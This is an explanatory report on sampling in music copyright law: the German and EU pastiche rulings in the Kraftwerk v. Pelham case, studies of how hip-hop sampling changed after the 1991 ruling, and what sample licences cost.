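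German law began with a rule very close to the Sixth Circuit's. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest German court for civil cases, held that copying even the smallest fragment of sound infringes the rights of the record's producer. It allowed one defence, a German doctrine called free use, but only for samplers who could not have recreated the sound themselves. In 2012 it decided that a capable producer in 1997 could have recreated the Kraftwerk rhythm, so Pelham lost. The American judges had offered replaying a sound as an alternative to licensing it, whereas the German court denied the defence to samplers who could have replayed it.

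The Federal Constitutional Court overturned those rulings in 2016, holding that they gave too little weight to artistic freedom. The judges reasoned that an owner can refuse a licence or ask any price, and that a replayed sound is no real substitute in hip-hop, where working with the original recording is part of the style. In Rose's history, judges softened strict mortgage rules in much the same way.

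The German judges then had to check whether EU law allowed them to be so generous. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that copying even a very short sample can infringe the record producer's right, unless the sampler uses it "in a modified form unrecognisable to the ear" (CJEU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’*, 2026). The court also ruled that the German doctrine of free use was contrary to EU law, as the law firm Heuking (2026) explains. Pelham's loop was recognisable, so he had no defence left, and in 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that he had infringed for part of the period.

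On June 7, 2021, a new German law allowed the use of published works for caricature, parody and pastiche. In April 2022 the appeal court in Hamburg ruled on "Nur mir" separately for three periods, because the law had changed twice. It rejected Kraftwerk's claims for the time before December 22, 2002, when the relevant EU directive took effect, and upheld them from then until June 2021. It rejected the claims from that date on because it found that the song was a pastiche.

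Much of the delay came from disputes over which law applied, or whether German law was compatible with the constitution or with EU law, rather than from vague law. Klassen-Rock counts five rounds at the Federal Court of Justice, one at the Constitutional Court and two references to the CJEU, many of them about these questions. The same kinds of disputes can hold up a bright-line rule, as they did with the strict German rule of 2008.

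### The 2026 test for pastiche

Nobody knew what "pastiche" meant in EU law, so in 2023 the Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU. Fifteen or more judges sitting together as the Grand Chamber answered on April 14, 2026. Their formal ruling appears in FRA's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), on the website of the EU's human rights agency. A pastiche must meet these conditions:

- It evokes one or more existing works.
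- It is noticeably different from them.
- It uses some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects.
- It uses them for an artistic or creative dialogue with those works that is "recognisable as such".

The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Sampling is one way to conduct it, and the CJEU described sampling as a form of artistic expression that the EU's charter of rights protects. But the court refused to treat pastiche as a catch-all exception for creative reuse, and said it doesn't cover concealed imitation or plagiarism.

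It is enough that someone who knows the older work could recognise the pastiche, so a court doesn't have to find out what the musician intended. This avoids relying on a producer's memory of his intentions years earlier, which has been a problem in other sampling cases. The test also works for obscure records, because it doesn't matter if most of the audience has never heard the source.

The pastiche test works differently from American fair use, although lawyers describe it as a balance between copyright and artistic freedom. The CJEU did most of the balancing itself when it chose the conditions. A musician has to meet all of them, so a strong dialogue with the old track can't make up for a new one that is hardly different from it. Judges may have to do more weighing at a later stage because, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Zwei Sekunden Kraftwerk, 27 Jahre Rechtsstreit*, European copyright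 exceptions must also not interfere with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* notes that the court did not explicitly consider that requirement, so national judges have little guidance on how strictly to apply it.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Emiliou, had suggested a narrower definition of pastiche in 2025. It would have required the new work to adopt the older one's distinctive "aesthetic language" and to be intended as a recognisable imitation. *Every breath you take is intertextual* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) explains that he thought artistic freedom should usually outweigh a record producer's rights, but that the balance might be different for the composition. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion, that recordings deserve more protection from small borrowings than compositions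 do.

The pastiche exception is also not automatically available across the EU, because the 2001 directive lets each member state choose whether to have it. Lacourt (2026), in *CJEU*, notes that a 2019 directive made the exception mandatory. That requirement applies to material that users upload to large sharing platforms, so a record sold in shops may still depend on national law.

### Three kinds of sample

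Together, the CJEU's two rulings divide samples by what a listener can hear. The table shows how they apply to one example of each kind. The last example is about copied lyrics because German courts recently heard a case on them.

| Example | Can someone who knows the source recognise it? | Is there a recognisable dialogue? | Result under the EU rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn hit in "Vogue", if the sampling happened | Probably not, after the filtering and pitch change | Not needed | Probably free under the 2019 ruling |
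| Kraftwerk loop in "Nur mir" | Yes | Yes, according to the German courts | Lawful in Germany since June 7, 2021 |
| Lyrics in the 2026 Frankfurt case | Yes | None that the defendants could show | Infringes without permission |

Under these rulings, a producer can safely alter a sample until nobody recognises it, or leave it recognisable and build something on the connection. The risk lies between the two, when listeners can still recognise the old record but the new one does little with it. Even a small change can therefore make a safe sample risky. A producer who slightly disguises a tribute may lose the pastiche defence without altering the sample enough to make it unrecognisable.

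The word "characteristic" creates another gap. Under the passage from the German judgment in *BGH* (Albrecht, 2026), dialogue requires elements typical of the work they come from. Suppose a drum collector recognises a plain snare hit from a particular record, but nothing about the hit is typical of that record. The hit is too recognisable to be free under the 2019 ruling and perhaps too ordinary to support a pastiche. Sampling the record's most famous two seconds could therefore be legally safer than sampling its least distinctive two seconds.

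For musical loops, pastiche looks more generous than fair use. Pelham would have trouble under *Warhol* because "Nur mir" doesn't criticise Kraftwerk and both tracks are commercial music. The CJEU expressly accepts tributes as pastiche, but in the United States the record company in the "Atomic Dog" case called its borrowing a tribute and lost. Drake would probably succeed under both tests, since his edited version of Jimmy Smith's recording clearly engages critically with the original.

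### What German courts have done since

On September 3, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice rejected Kraftwerk's appeal and confirmed that the loop had been lawful as a pastiche since June 2021. It relied on the Hamburg court's findings, which according to the CJEU were that "Nur mir" engages artistically with the rhythm in a different genre, and that people can still recognise the allusion despite the slower tempo and shifted metre. Fiedler stresses that the judges did not declare short samples free to use. The copying affected the rights of the record producers, performers and composers, and was lawful only under the exception.

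According to the official summary in Beckmann (2026), *Volltext BGH liegt vor*, the court also ruled that an owner usually can't use unfair competition law against an imitation that copyright law permits. Otherwise, the same loop could be a lawful pastiche under copyright law and still bring liability for unfair competition.

Pelham may still owe damages for the years before the new law, which is why *BGH gibt im Sampling-Streit um Kraftwerk-Beat Produzent Moses Pelham teilweise Recht* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026) described the result as a partial victory. *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling* (Preiss, 2026) reported that a decision on those damages was due before the end of 2026.

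The appeal court in Frankfurt applied the test four weeks later. In 2025 a woman had written lyrics about her own life, and about three months after her song came out, another singer released two versions of a song containing substantial parts of them. The second singer claimed pastiche as a fallback defence. Pfitzer (2026), in *Songtext geschützt trotz KI*, explains that the defence failed because her side never showed where or how the new song entered into a dialogue with the lyrics, and comparing the two texts showed only that they matched. The claimant's lawyer, quoted in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander* (Schlinger, 2026), called the judgment the first final decision on pastiche since the September ruling.

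The case was easy, though, because the court found the lack of dialogue obvious. The ruling mostly confirms that defendants have to explain how their work is in dialogue with the source and can't just call it pastiche. A harder case would be a producer who moves a famous riff into a new genre, changes the tempo and offers no further connection with the source.

### Whether the law has become more certain

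*BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that Andreas Walter, the lawyer for Pelham, who won the case, said musicians now have legal certainty, because sampling as recognisable dialogue is allowed and secret copying isn't. Klassen-Rock likewise writes that the concept of pastiche has finally taken shape and gives music producers noticeably more freedom.

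Kraftwerk's Ralf Hütter replied that the courts still haven't explained when borrowing becomes dialogue and when it is illegal sampling. The German music industry association (BVMI) said that if moving a recognisable sample into another genre and changing its musical setting is enough, nobody can tell which commercial samples still need a licence. Both have an interest in a narrow exception, but the objection is a good one. Many hip-hop producers routinely move a sound into another genre, slow it down and change the rhythm around it. If those findings were sufficient in "Nur mir", the dialogue requirement may exclude very little, and if something else about the song mattered, later producers need to know what it was.

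Commentators with less at stake are also divided. *Pelham II (C-590/23)*, by the law firm De Bandt, presents the CJEU's judgment as a clarification after more than two decades of litigation. IPKat finds passages in it that could support very different arguments, and expects lawyers to quote whichever suits them. The British Copyright Council's *Pastiche the scope of the existing exceptions is being tested* says of the judgment that "one probably needs to read it often enough to understand it".

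The law is clearer on some points than it was before 2026: sampling can be pastiche, a tribute counts, intention doesn't matter, and hidden copying is outside the exception. The meaning of "dialogue" is still uncertain, and it will decide most disputes over recognisable loops. Further cases could make it clearer, as Kaplow's theory predicts for a standard that courts apply often. For now, a producer releasing a record has only two examples to compare it with, a lawful loop and an unlawful set of lyrics.

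Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* predicts that the exception will matter more in negotiations than in court. A musician with a believable pastiche argument may get a cheaper licence, because the owner risks receiving nothing. Johnston described the same kind of bargaining, and again it helps only musicians who could afford to go to court. The article also notes that a narrow or uncertain exception protects little-known musicians whose recordings are sampled in someone else's hit. Distributors usually require artists to promise that they hold all the necessary rights, so a musician with a good pastiche defence may still need a licence to get the record released.

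## How sampling changed after the court rulings

Labels and distributors set their own conditions, so a court ruling can change music more or less than you would expect from its wording. The best evidence comes from American hip-hop around 1991, when Judge Duffy ruled against Biz Markie, because several researchers have counted the samples in songs from that period. Hit rap songs contained fewer samples after the ruling than just before. But producers didn't stop sampling, and it is hard to tell how much of the change the ruling caused.

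### Two counts of samples per song

In *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*, McLeish (2023) identified the samples in about 50 charting hip-hop songs from each year between 1988 and 1993. She started from WhoSampled, a fan-compiled database, and checked its entries by ear. Her selection includes pop-rap acts such as MC Hammer and Vanilla Ice, whom historians of sampling usually leave out.

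*How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample-Based Hip-Hop* (Sewell, 2014) had already studied five groups that released sample-based music both before and after 1991: Salt-N-Pepa, Public Enemy, A Tribe Called Quest, De La Soul and the Beastie Boys. The table gives the average number of samples per song in both studies, based on the comparison in *All Samples Cleared!* (McLeish, 2020).

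| Year | Sewell (five groups) | McLeish (charting songs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1989 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 1990 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1991 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 1992 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1993 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Both averages rise to a peak and then fall by about half. Their levels aren't comparable because the two researchers counted samples differently. Tone Loc's "Funky Cold Medina" combines a Rolling Stones cowbell, Gap Band drums, a Kiss guitar and a full-band passage from Foreigner. McLeish counted these as four samples, while Sewell's method counts such a combination as one.

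McLeish also objects that Sewell's groups, apart from Salt-N-Pepa, were known for sampling more than their contemporaries. With only five groups, a year's average also depends heavily on which of them released an album that year. Single songs can shift McLeish's own averages too. Leaving out Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads", which has 23 samples, would lower her 1988 average from 3.2 to about 2.8. The difference between 4.4 and 4.3 is therefore too small to show a change, but the fall to 2.5 is too large for one or two unusual songs to explain.

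Sampling differed greatly between kinds of hip-hop, which the averages don't show. In McLeish's selection, one song from 1988 and nine from 1990 had ten or more samples. One of the nine was N.W.A.'s "100 Miles and Runnin'", with 17, so the guitar riff in the *Bridgeport* case was one of many samples in the song. The most in any song was 14 in 1991 and 11 in 1992. By 1993, a single song had seven and most had one to three.

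Artists who had always used one or two samples per song carried on much as before. DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince's 1988 hit "Parents Just Don't Understand" has two samples, and their 1993 single "I'm Looking for the One" has one. But Public Enemy went from 23 samples in "Baseheads" to four in "I Stand Accused" (1994).

McLeish expected songs without samples to become more common after the ruling, but they became rarer. They made up about 10% of the songs from 1989 to 1991 and a smaller share after that. More songs used samples, though each used fewer, so the usual story that lawsuits killed sampling is wrong, at least for hits.

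### The samples that disappeared

McLeish sorted the samples using Sewell's system. Structural samples are loops that form a song's groove. Surface samples are brief sounds on top of the groove, such as a brass hit once every bar, a James Brown shout or a fanfare at the start. Lyric samples contain words a listener can make out.

In 1988, structural and lyric samples each made up about 40% of the total, and surface samples made up the rest. By 1993, structural samples had reached 59%, while surface samples had fallen to a low of 7.38%. Multiplying these shares by the averages in the table shows which types declined. Structural samples rose slightly, from about 1.3 per song in 1988 to 1.5 in 1993, while surface samples fell from about 0.6 per song to 0.2.

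The drop in sampling is what one would expect if each sample had become a separate expense. Suppose, using invented figures, that clearing any sample costs at least $2,000 in fees and paperwork. A producer will pay that for a loop that the whole song is built on, but not for a horn hit that adds $300 to the record's value. Producers also made more use of the samples they kept. They increasingly looped a passage of a whole band, rather than drums alone, and repeated a sampled phrase as a chorus instead of using it once. One licence covers a phrase however often it recurs in the song.

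The horn hit that Madonna's producer allegedly took for "Vogue" would count as a surface sample. Surface samples, which nearly vanished, are therefore also the type that a *de minimis* test is most likely to protect, although many are recognisable. Economic theory predicts that a strict licensing rule will stop some samples that do owners no harm, and the loss of horn hits and shouts looks like a good example. Owners gained little from that loss, since a producer who drops a horn hit doesn't pay for it.

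McLeish's count also supports the prediction that musicians would turn to replaying old parts, which is called interpolation. By 1993, 60% of the songs in her count contained an interpolation. Snoop Doggy Dogg's "Who Am I? (What's My Name?)" has two samples and seven interpolations, one of which is the song's main hook. But McLeish doesn't attribute this only to the law. Producers such as Dr. Dre also liked controlling each instrument separately, which is difficult with a finished recording.

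The count covers only samples that somebody could detect by ear. After a frightening lawsuit, producers had more reason to disguise their samples, and a brief sound is easier to disguise than a loop, so some of the surface samples missing from the count may still be on the records.

### Two attempts to isolate the effect of the ruling

Counting samples before and after a ruling doesn't show how sampling would have changed without it. Watson (2024), in *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music*, tried to estimate this by treating federal court decisions that strengthened copyright as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. He found that sampling decreased significantly after the 1991 decision.

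Watson found that the decline in sampling after 1991 came almost entirely from songs using fewer samples each, rather than from fewer songs using samples. Either change can reduce the total by the same amount. If ten songs have four samples each, the total halves if every song drops to two, or if five songs stop sampling and the others keep their four. McLeish found much the same pattern in her charts, and since Watson collected his own data, the agreement is fairly strong evidence for it.

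Watson also found that producers drew on a less diverse range of older music, and that the most prominent artists cut back the most. The second finding suggests that fear of lawsuits mattered, because a hit record is usually more worth suing over than an obscure one. A change in taste would not obviously affect famous artists more. But prominent artists may also have had more samples to cut. In McLeish's selection, the big reductions came from heavy samplers like Public Enemy, while the equally famous Fresh Prince hardly changed. Confirming that fame made the difference would require comparing famous and obscure artists who had used similar numbers of samples before 1991.

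In a master's thesis titled *All Samples Cleared!*, Saúde (2020) found no statistically significant effect on the number of samples in hit songs or on the share of samples that musicians had replayed. Saúde compared 16 *Billboard* hip-hop, rap and R&B charts of 50 songs each, eight from before the ruling and eight from after it. The average number of samples per chart rose from 48.25 to 63.375, and the replayed share rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The thesis and McLeish's dissertation are both named after the album that Biz Markie released after losing in court, which has four samples, compared with 12 on his previous album.

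The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Saúde's charts included R&B and averaged only about one sample per song at a time when McLeish's songs averaged four. If rap took up more of the chart over these years, Saúde's total could rise even while each rap song used fewer samples. That total also includes replayed parts, which McLeish counted separately and found to be increasing.

Saúde also had no information about samples for an average of 15.75 songs per chart before the ruling and 11.375 after it. Excluding those songs, the average number of samples per song still rose, from about 1.4 to 1.6. But the excluded songs may differ from the rest, and eight charts on each side of the ruling are too few to detect anything but a large change. The thesis does support the finding that songs with samples became more common, since their number rose by about seven per chart.

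### Why the timing is awkward

Judge Duffy ruled on December 17, 1991, so his ruling can't have affected songs released earlier that year. Yet the average for Sewell's five groups fell most steeply in 1991, from 4.0 to 2.7. McLeish's average hardly changed that year and dropped in 1992. Even the 1992 drop came quickly for an effect of the ruling, since musicians had probably finished many of the songs on the early 1992 charts before they heard about it.

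An early fall in sampling doesn't rule out the law as a cause. McLeish describes several disputes that settled before judgment, including Queen's with Vanilla Ice, Rick James's with MC Hammer and the Turtles' with De La Soul. McLeish also quotes Chuck D, who recalled that Public Enemy had to change its whole style "by 1991" because it was "too expensive to defend against a claim". A musician can face that cost whether or not a court has ruled against sampling.

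If Chuck D's explanation is right, part of the decline happened while the law was unsettled. That part would be evidence of how musicians respond to vague law when defending themselves costs more than giving in. A bright-line rule would therefore not explain the whole decline.

Judge Duffy's ruling bound no other court, and Kemp describes it as forceful but vague because Duffy didn't say how much sampling would be permissible. Kemp says it created a culture of fear in the industry. Labels that responded by requiring a licence for every sample were following a stricter rule than any appeals court had adopted. Economic theory predicts that companies will set strict rules for themselves when the law is unclear. The Sixth Circuit adopted the labels' rule thirteen years after Duffy's decision.

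### Gangsta rap as a rival explanation

Hip-hop was changing for other reasons too. Dr. Dre's *The Chronic* (December 1992) and Snoop Doggy Dogg's *Doggystyle* (1993) were in a style called G-funk, which used synthesisers, live instruments and slow, smooth grooves. Many artists imitated it, and producers who wanted that sound had little use for dense collages of samples, regardless of the law. Public Enemy's "I Stand Accused" has a slower beat and a sung hook in the new style, so the group may have dropped most of its samples partly to keep up with fashion.

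But some earlier gangsta rap used many samples. Dr. Dre, one of the producers of "100 Miles and Runnin'", also produced Above the Law's "Murder Rap" in 1990, which has ten. In 1993 he made "What's My Name?", which has two. He was still making gangsta rap, so the genre's growing popularity can't by itself explain why he used fewer samples. McLeish thinks he turned to interpolation partly because of the risk of lawsuits and the cost of licensing recordings.

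The effects of taste and law are therefore hard to separate. If legal risk pushed an influential producer towards replayed parts, and others copied him because they liked the result, the law helped cause their choices even if they never thought about copyright. A statistical comparison that held musical style constant would miss that part of the effect, while one that ignored style would count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the law. McLeish concludes that the ruling played an important role but was not necessarily the only cause, which seems a fair reading of her evidence.

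### Joo's case that copyright did not suppress sampling

Thomas Joo, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argued in "Remix Without Romance" (2011) that the conflict between copyright and hip-hop is largely a myth. A 2012 Copyhype blog post summarises his argument, and Joo thanked its author for the accurate summary. Joo was disputing an account given by Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola, among others. *Creative License*, an extract from their book published in PopMatters, describes a golden age between roughly 1987 and 1992, after which legal and bureaucratic demands "forcefully constrained" what producers could do.

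Joo points out that paying for borrowed music was normal in hip-hop from its first hit record. The defendants in *Grand Upright* conceded that they needed permission, so Judge Duffy did not have to decide whether unlicensed sampling infringes. Joo also argues that by the late 1980s the industry routinely sought permission for both long samples and brief, chopped-up ones. Producers licensed samples on many of the albums that critics say nobody could make today, and he thinks such albums became rarer mainly because tastes changed.

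Hein, a musician who works with samples, replies in *Sampling and semiotic democracy*. He accepts the correction about *Grand Upright*, and agrees that the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* and De La Soul's *3 Feet High and Rising* made good profits with licensed samples. But he thinks Joo confuses escaping punishment with having permission. Joo cites "Lesson 1", Double Dee and Steinski's 1983 collage of famous records, as evidence that copyright did not hinder this kind of work. Hein says its makers had no licences and never released it commercially. It became influential because radio and club DJs played it illegally, so its survival shows that nobody enforced the law against it.

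Joo's description of industry practice is also hard to reconcile with the brief that the labels' trade body filed in *Bridgeport*. The brief suggests that the labels did not clear every sample, though they had an interest in the outcome of the case.

According to Hein, Joo also attributes the decline of dense collages to rising fees, as owners asked for more money when hip-hop became more profitable. This is probably true, but copyright is still part of the cause, because the owner of a drum break can charge more only if the producer needs a licence or fears needing one. Even when a legal right doesn't change, it can restrict sampling much more once the music makes enough money for owners to enforce it.

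Joo is right that copyright did not stop hip-hop musicians from sampling, and McLeish's finding that the share of sample-free songs fell supports him. Joo is less convincing about collage. McLeish found that the densest songs had gone from the charts by 1993, and changing taste explains only part of that. Sewell takes a middle position, arguing that the groups found inventive ways to work with fewer samples and that the results were not simply good or bad. That is a reasonable judgement about the music, but it doesn't settle whether the restriction was worth having, because musicians can adapt well even to a pointless rule.

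### What happens when copyright ends

The clearest measurement of how copyright affects musical borrowing concerns works from the early twentieth century. In *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation*, Didwania (2018) used an online database of sampling to see how often later musicians drew on them. She estimates that copyright reduces the use of a work to less than half of what it would be in the public domain. In an earlier draft, Didwania (2016) put the figure at roughly 25% to 50% of the public-domain level, for uses between 1923 and 2013.

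Her design avoids some of the problems of studying the 1991 ruling, which affected the whole industry at once. Copyrights in different songs expire in different years, so she could compare each song before and after expiry and also allow for years in which musicians borrowed more from old music in general. The comparison within each song keeps songs that were always popular from distorting the result.

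She then repeated the calculation with false expiry dates two, five and ten years before or after the real ones. If interest in these songs had merely been growing over the decades, the false dates should also have shown an effect. She found no significant effect for them, which suggests that the real date mattered.

Didwania's study measures the effect of copyright ending, which is a bigger change than a switch from a strict test to a lenient one. When copyright ends, a musician can use the work without a licence, however long or recognisable the sample. A change from the Sixth Circuit's rule to the Ninth Circuit's would free only copying that audiences don't recognise. The estimate is therefore informative about how needing permission affects sampling, but it can't be used to predict what a *de minimis* exception would do.

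The expired copyrights in her study also covered compositions, not recordings, because federal copyright did not cover recordings made before 1972 during the years she studied. Their expiry freed musicians to replay an old tune, so the results may not carry over to copying the sounds on a record.

### The rulings of 2005 and 2016

There is very little evidence that *Bridgeport* in 2005 or *VMG Salsoul* in 2016 had a separate effect on how musicians sample. McLeish's and Saúde's data end in 1993, and the decline that Watson reports followed the 1991 decision. Didwania's data run past 2005, but they concern the end of copyright.

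Descriptions of changing styles don't show how much *Bridgeport* changed sampling. Sinnreich, writing in the *International Journal of Communication*, cites two scholars who describe commercial hip-hop turning away from collages of samples after prominent lawsuits at the turn of the century. That shift came after the change McLeish measured and before the final *Bridgeport* opinion. Joo thought *Bridgeport* only confirmed what the industry already did. If he was wrong and labels had been leaving small samples unlicensed, the ruling gave them a reason to stop, but nobody has shown how many did.

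WJLTA's *The “Veto Power” of Fragments*, a law-journal article about the delays to an A$AP Rocky album, blames a more recent combination of strict law and software that recognises even heavily altered samples. It argues that thousands of independent artists now abandon projects because they can't get permission. This is plausible, but the article supports it with an argument and an example and doesn't count the abandoned projects.

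We would expect *VMG Salsoul* to have only a small effect, because records are released nationwide and trials are expensive. That prediction is unconfirmed, because nobody has measured sampling closely enough to detect even a moderate change.

The effect of the rulings on sampling would be difficult to measure. Researchers can't simply compare musicians in the two circuits, who release records nationally and often use the same distributors. Databases such as WhoSampled have a worse problem, because they depend on listeners recognising the source, and the 2016 ruling made lawful only samples that an average audience would not recognise. Producers in California could have doubled their use of disguised horn hits since 2016 without any visible change in the databases. Their studio files, or the labels' records of which samples they decided to license, would be much better evidence.

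## How samples are licensed and what licences cost

Labels and publishers rarely disclose what they charge for a sample, so public information about prices comes mainly from interviews, lawyers' guides and complaints by musicians who have paid. These sources are largely consistent on how clearance works, and roughly consistent on what it costs.

### One clearance, step by step

A producer who has built a track around four bars of a 1974 soul record first has to find out who owns the recording, since the label named on the sleeve may have sold its catalogue decades ago. She also has to find everyone who controls the composition, which can include several songwriters, publishers, administrators and estates, according to Symphonic's *How to Clear a Sample* (2026). DMG Clearances, a sample clearance firm, charges $150 a song for research alone.

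Ownership of a sampled song can still be in dispute years after the sample is released. The rapper Ghostface Killah sampled the theme of a 1960s *Iron Man* television show on an album released in 2000. The songwriter eventually sued him and his label, and a trial court dismissed the claim because it thought Marvel Comics owned the copyright. In 2016 an appeals court revived the case, which then settled, according to ACC Docket's *Music Sampling*.

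Next, the producer writes to both sides. Symphonic advises her to say how much she has sampled, where it appears, what kind of release she plans and whether the song is already out. According to Tracklib's *Sample Clearance*, most owners want to hear the track before they answer, and major labels often want the finished song. She therefore has to pay to make the track before she knows whether she can release it.

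If the owners agree, they negotiate terms. The simplest deal is a buyout, a single payment for permanent use. More often, the recording's owner wants an advance plus a royalty on each copy, and the publisher wants part-ownership of the new song. Some owners also ask for a rollover, a further payment when sales pass an agreed number.

Norek, in *You Can't Sing without the Bling*, interviewed label and publishing staff in 2003 and explains how a publisher might calculate an advance. A song then earned its writers and publishers eight cents for each copy sold. A publisher who took half of the new song and assumed sales of 100,000 copies would ask for

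100,000 × $0.08 × 50% = $4,000

Either owner can refuse for any reason or not reply, and consent from only one is not enough. The producer then has to remove the sample, replay it, abandon the track or release it without a licence. *Envisioning a Compulsory-Licensing System for Digital Samples Through Emergent Technologies* (Sabbagh, 2019) mentions an artist who licenses the major samples on a track but does not license the minor ones.

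### What the two licences cost

The table gives three sets of American prices. The 2010 figures come from the handbook *Kohn on Music Licensing*, as reported in Pelletier's *Sampling the Circuits* (2012). The last row comes from *Pick Me Pick Me The New Copyright Lottery*, an undated article by the law firm McPherson LLP.

| Source | Recording | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Norek, 2003 prices | $1,500 for up to three seconds used once; $1,500 to $5,000 if looped; tens of thousands for longer loops | 15% of the new song for a trivial sample, often 66% for an important loop |
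| Kohn, 2010 prices, in Pelletier | $2,500 to $20,000 as a flat fee, or an advance from $5,000 plus 0.5 to 5 cents a copy | Not given |
| McPherson LLP, undated | Advance of $2,000 to $15,000, plus 2 to 7 cents a copy | Usually 15% to 50% of the new song |

Sabbagh gives somewhat lower advances, of $250 to $5,000 for one licence and at least $1,000 for the other. He says the recording's owner takes 15% to 50% of the song's income and the publisher gets the rollover. Norek and McPherson LLP both say the publisher takes the percentage, so Sabbagh has probably switched the owner and the publisher.

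Famous recordings can cost far more. Pelletier reports that Kanye West nearly paid more than $150,000 for a small sample of Lauryn Hill. Norek found that a label spending $300,000 on a hip-hop album would commonly set aside $60,000 for samples, and that the artist often had to pay any excess. A later estimate in Sabbagh puts the upfront fees for an album at $100,000 to $150,000.

These are working estimates by people in the trade, not averages from a survey of contracts. They show what a producer can expect owners to ask for, but not how often owners refuse or what they eventually accept. Symphonic's 2026 guide warns that terms can vary widely.

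### When the demands exceed the song's income

A producer who can afford any one of these licences may be unable to afford three. Economists call this royalty stacking. Suppose an album sells for $15, has 15 songs and pays the artist 13% of the price, the royalty rate in Norek's article. The artist gets $1.95 an album, or 13 cents a song. Each song's composition earns another eight cents. Suppose also that one song contains three samples, and each owner asks for terms within the ranges above.

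| Per copy | The song earns | The owners of the three samples ask for | Left for the new artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 8 cents | 50% + 40% + 25% = 115%, or 9.2 cents | −1.2 cents |
| Recording | 13 cents | 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 cents | −1 cent |
| Total | 21 cents | 23.2 cents | −2.2 cents |

The artist would have kept 12 cents a copy with only the first sample, but with all three loses $2,200 on 100,000 copies, and the loss grows as more copies sell.

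The owners lose too, because nobody will release a song on these terms. If they all cut their demands by a third, they would share about 15.5 cents a copy and the artist would keep 5.5 cents. But each owner would rather the others cut theirs. The last to sign also has the most power, since a refusal wastes everything the producer has spent on the other licences.

Sampling a record that itself contains samples adds more owners to license from. Jay-Z's "Takeover" uses about two seconds of KRS-One's voice. Willey (2014) writes in *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* that Jay-Z also had to license the other samples in KRS-One's song, although listeners can't hear them in "Takeover". One came from a cover of a song based on a nineteenth-century folk song that Alan and John Lomax had collected and copyrighted in 1934. According to Meghan Drury's review of McLeod and DiCola's *Creative License*,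 this is why Alan Lomax has a songwriting credit on "Takeover" and his estate could collect royalties from it.

Some statistical evidence from film music suggests that extra owners prevent deals. Film producers need permission from every publisher that co-owns a song, and samplers need those permissions as well as the record label's. Caoui and Galasso (2024) found that films were less likely to use songs whose copyright was split among more publishers, and that such splits have become much more common over the past twenty years. The first finding is a correlation, and songs with many writers may differ in other ways.

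Bargaining can also fail with a single owner. DiCola (2010), in *Sequential Musical Creation and Sample Licensing*, adapted a model from the economics of patents to show why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a track will cost $6,000 to make and earn $10,000. If the producer and the owner bargained beforehand, they could split the $4,000 profit. But the owner wants to hear the track first, and by then the producer has spent the $6,000. If they now split the $10,000 equally, the producer gets $5,000 and loses $1,000 overall, so a producer who foresees this won't make the track.

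DiCola points out that the sampled musician also has costs to recover, and theory alone can't determine which side is more likely to be underpaid. He criticizes the courts, especially the Sixth Circuit, for considering mostly the sampled musician's incentives.

### What two famous albums would cost today

*Creative License* (2011), by McLeod and DiCola, contains the best-known estimate of what it would cost to clear albums made from many samples. McLeod and DiCola interviewed more than 100 musicians, managers, lawyers and others, and priced the samples on two older albums at the rates current when they wrote. Willey reports that, by their estimate, Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on each copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*, and the Beastie Boys $7.87 on each copy of *Paul's Boutique*.

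McLeod described the method in an interview quoted in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive*. The two authors worked through each album song by song and sample by sample, and DiCola calculated the result from the number and type of samples. *Paul's Boutique* had sold about 2.5 million copies, so the total loss is

2,500,000 × $7.87 = $19.7 million

McLeod rounded this to $20 million. ACC Docket gives the loss on *Fear of a Black Planet* as $5 million, which at $4.47 a copy implies sales of about 1.1 million.

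The $7.87 estimate looks reasonable given the prices in the table. *Paul's Boutique* reportedly has at least 125 samples. At McPherson LLP's rates of 2 to 7 cents each, royalties for the recordings alone would come to between $2.50 and $8.75 a copy, and the publishers would want their shares on top of that.

Capitol Records paid about $250,000 to clear the samples on *Paul's Boutique*, which it released in 1989. That is roughly $2,000 a sample, or 10 cents for each of the 2.5 million copies sold. Under the newer terms, the album would not have earned back the cost of its samples, even with those sales. Much of the difference comes from how owners charge. A buyout is a flat fee, so its cost per copy falls as sales grow, while a per-copy royalty does not fall.

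A group facing those prices would have used fewer samples, as Public Enemy did, rather than lose $20 million. Owners might also have accepted less if the alternative was no album and no fee. On the other hand, Willey notes that the estimate assumes the group got its licences before release, and later ones would probably have cost more. The figures are best read as a measure of how unaffordable this way of making records has become, not of what it costs to license the one or two samples in an ordinary hip-hop song.

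### Why it costs more to ask after release

A producer who asks for a licence after releasing a record can no longer leave the sample out of that release. Suppose a guitar sample adds $3,000 to a record's value. Before release, the label won't pay more than that for a licence, because it could drop the guitar. Once the label has manufactured the record and paid for a video, the record may be about to earn $80,000, and removing the sample would mean withdrawing the record. An owner who can get an injunction, a court order to stop sales, can then ask for much more than $3,000, even though the sample adds no more value than before.

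Norek reports that some labels have stopped manufacturing an album, or pulled finished copies from shops, because a sample was not yet cleared. Sometimes the artist or producer had hidden the sample from the label to save money. Clearance companies also charge more for late requests. For songs already released, DMG Clearances charges a higher service fee of $550 each for the recording and the composition at the first stage, not including the licences themselves.

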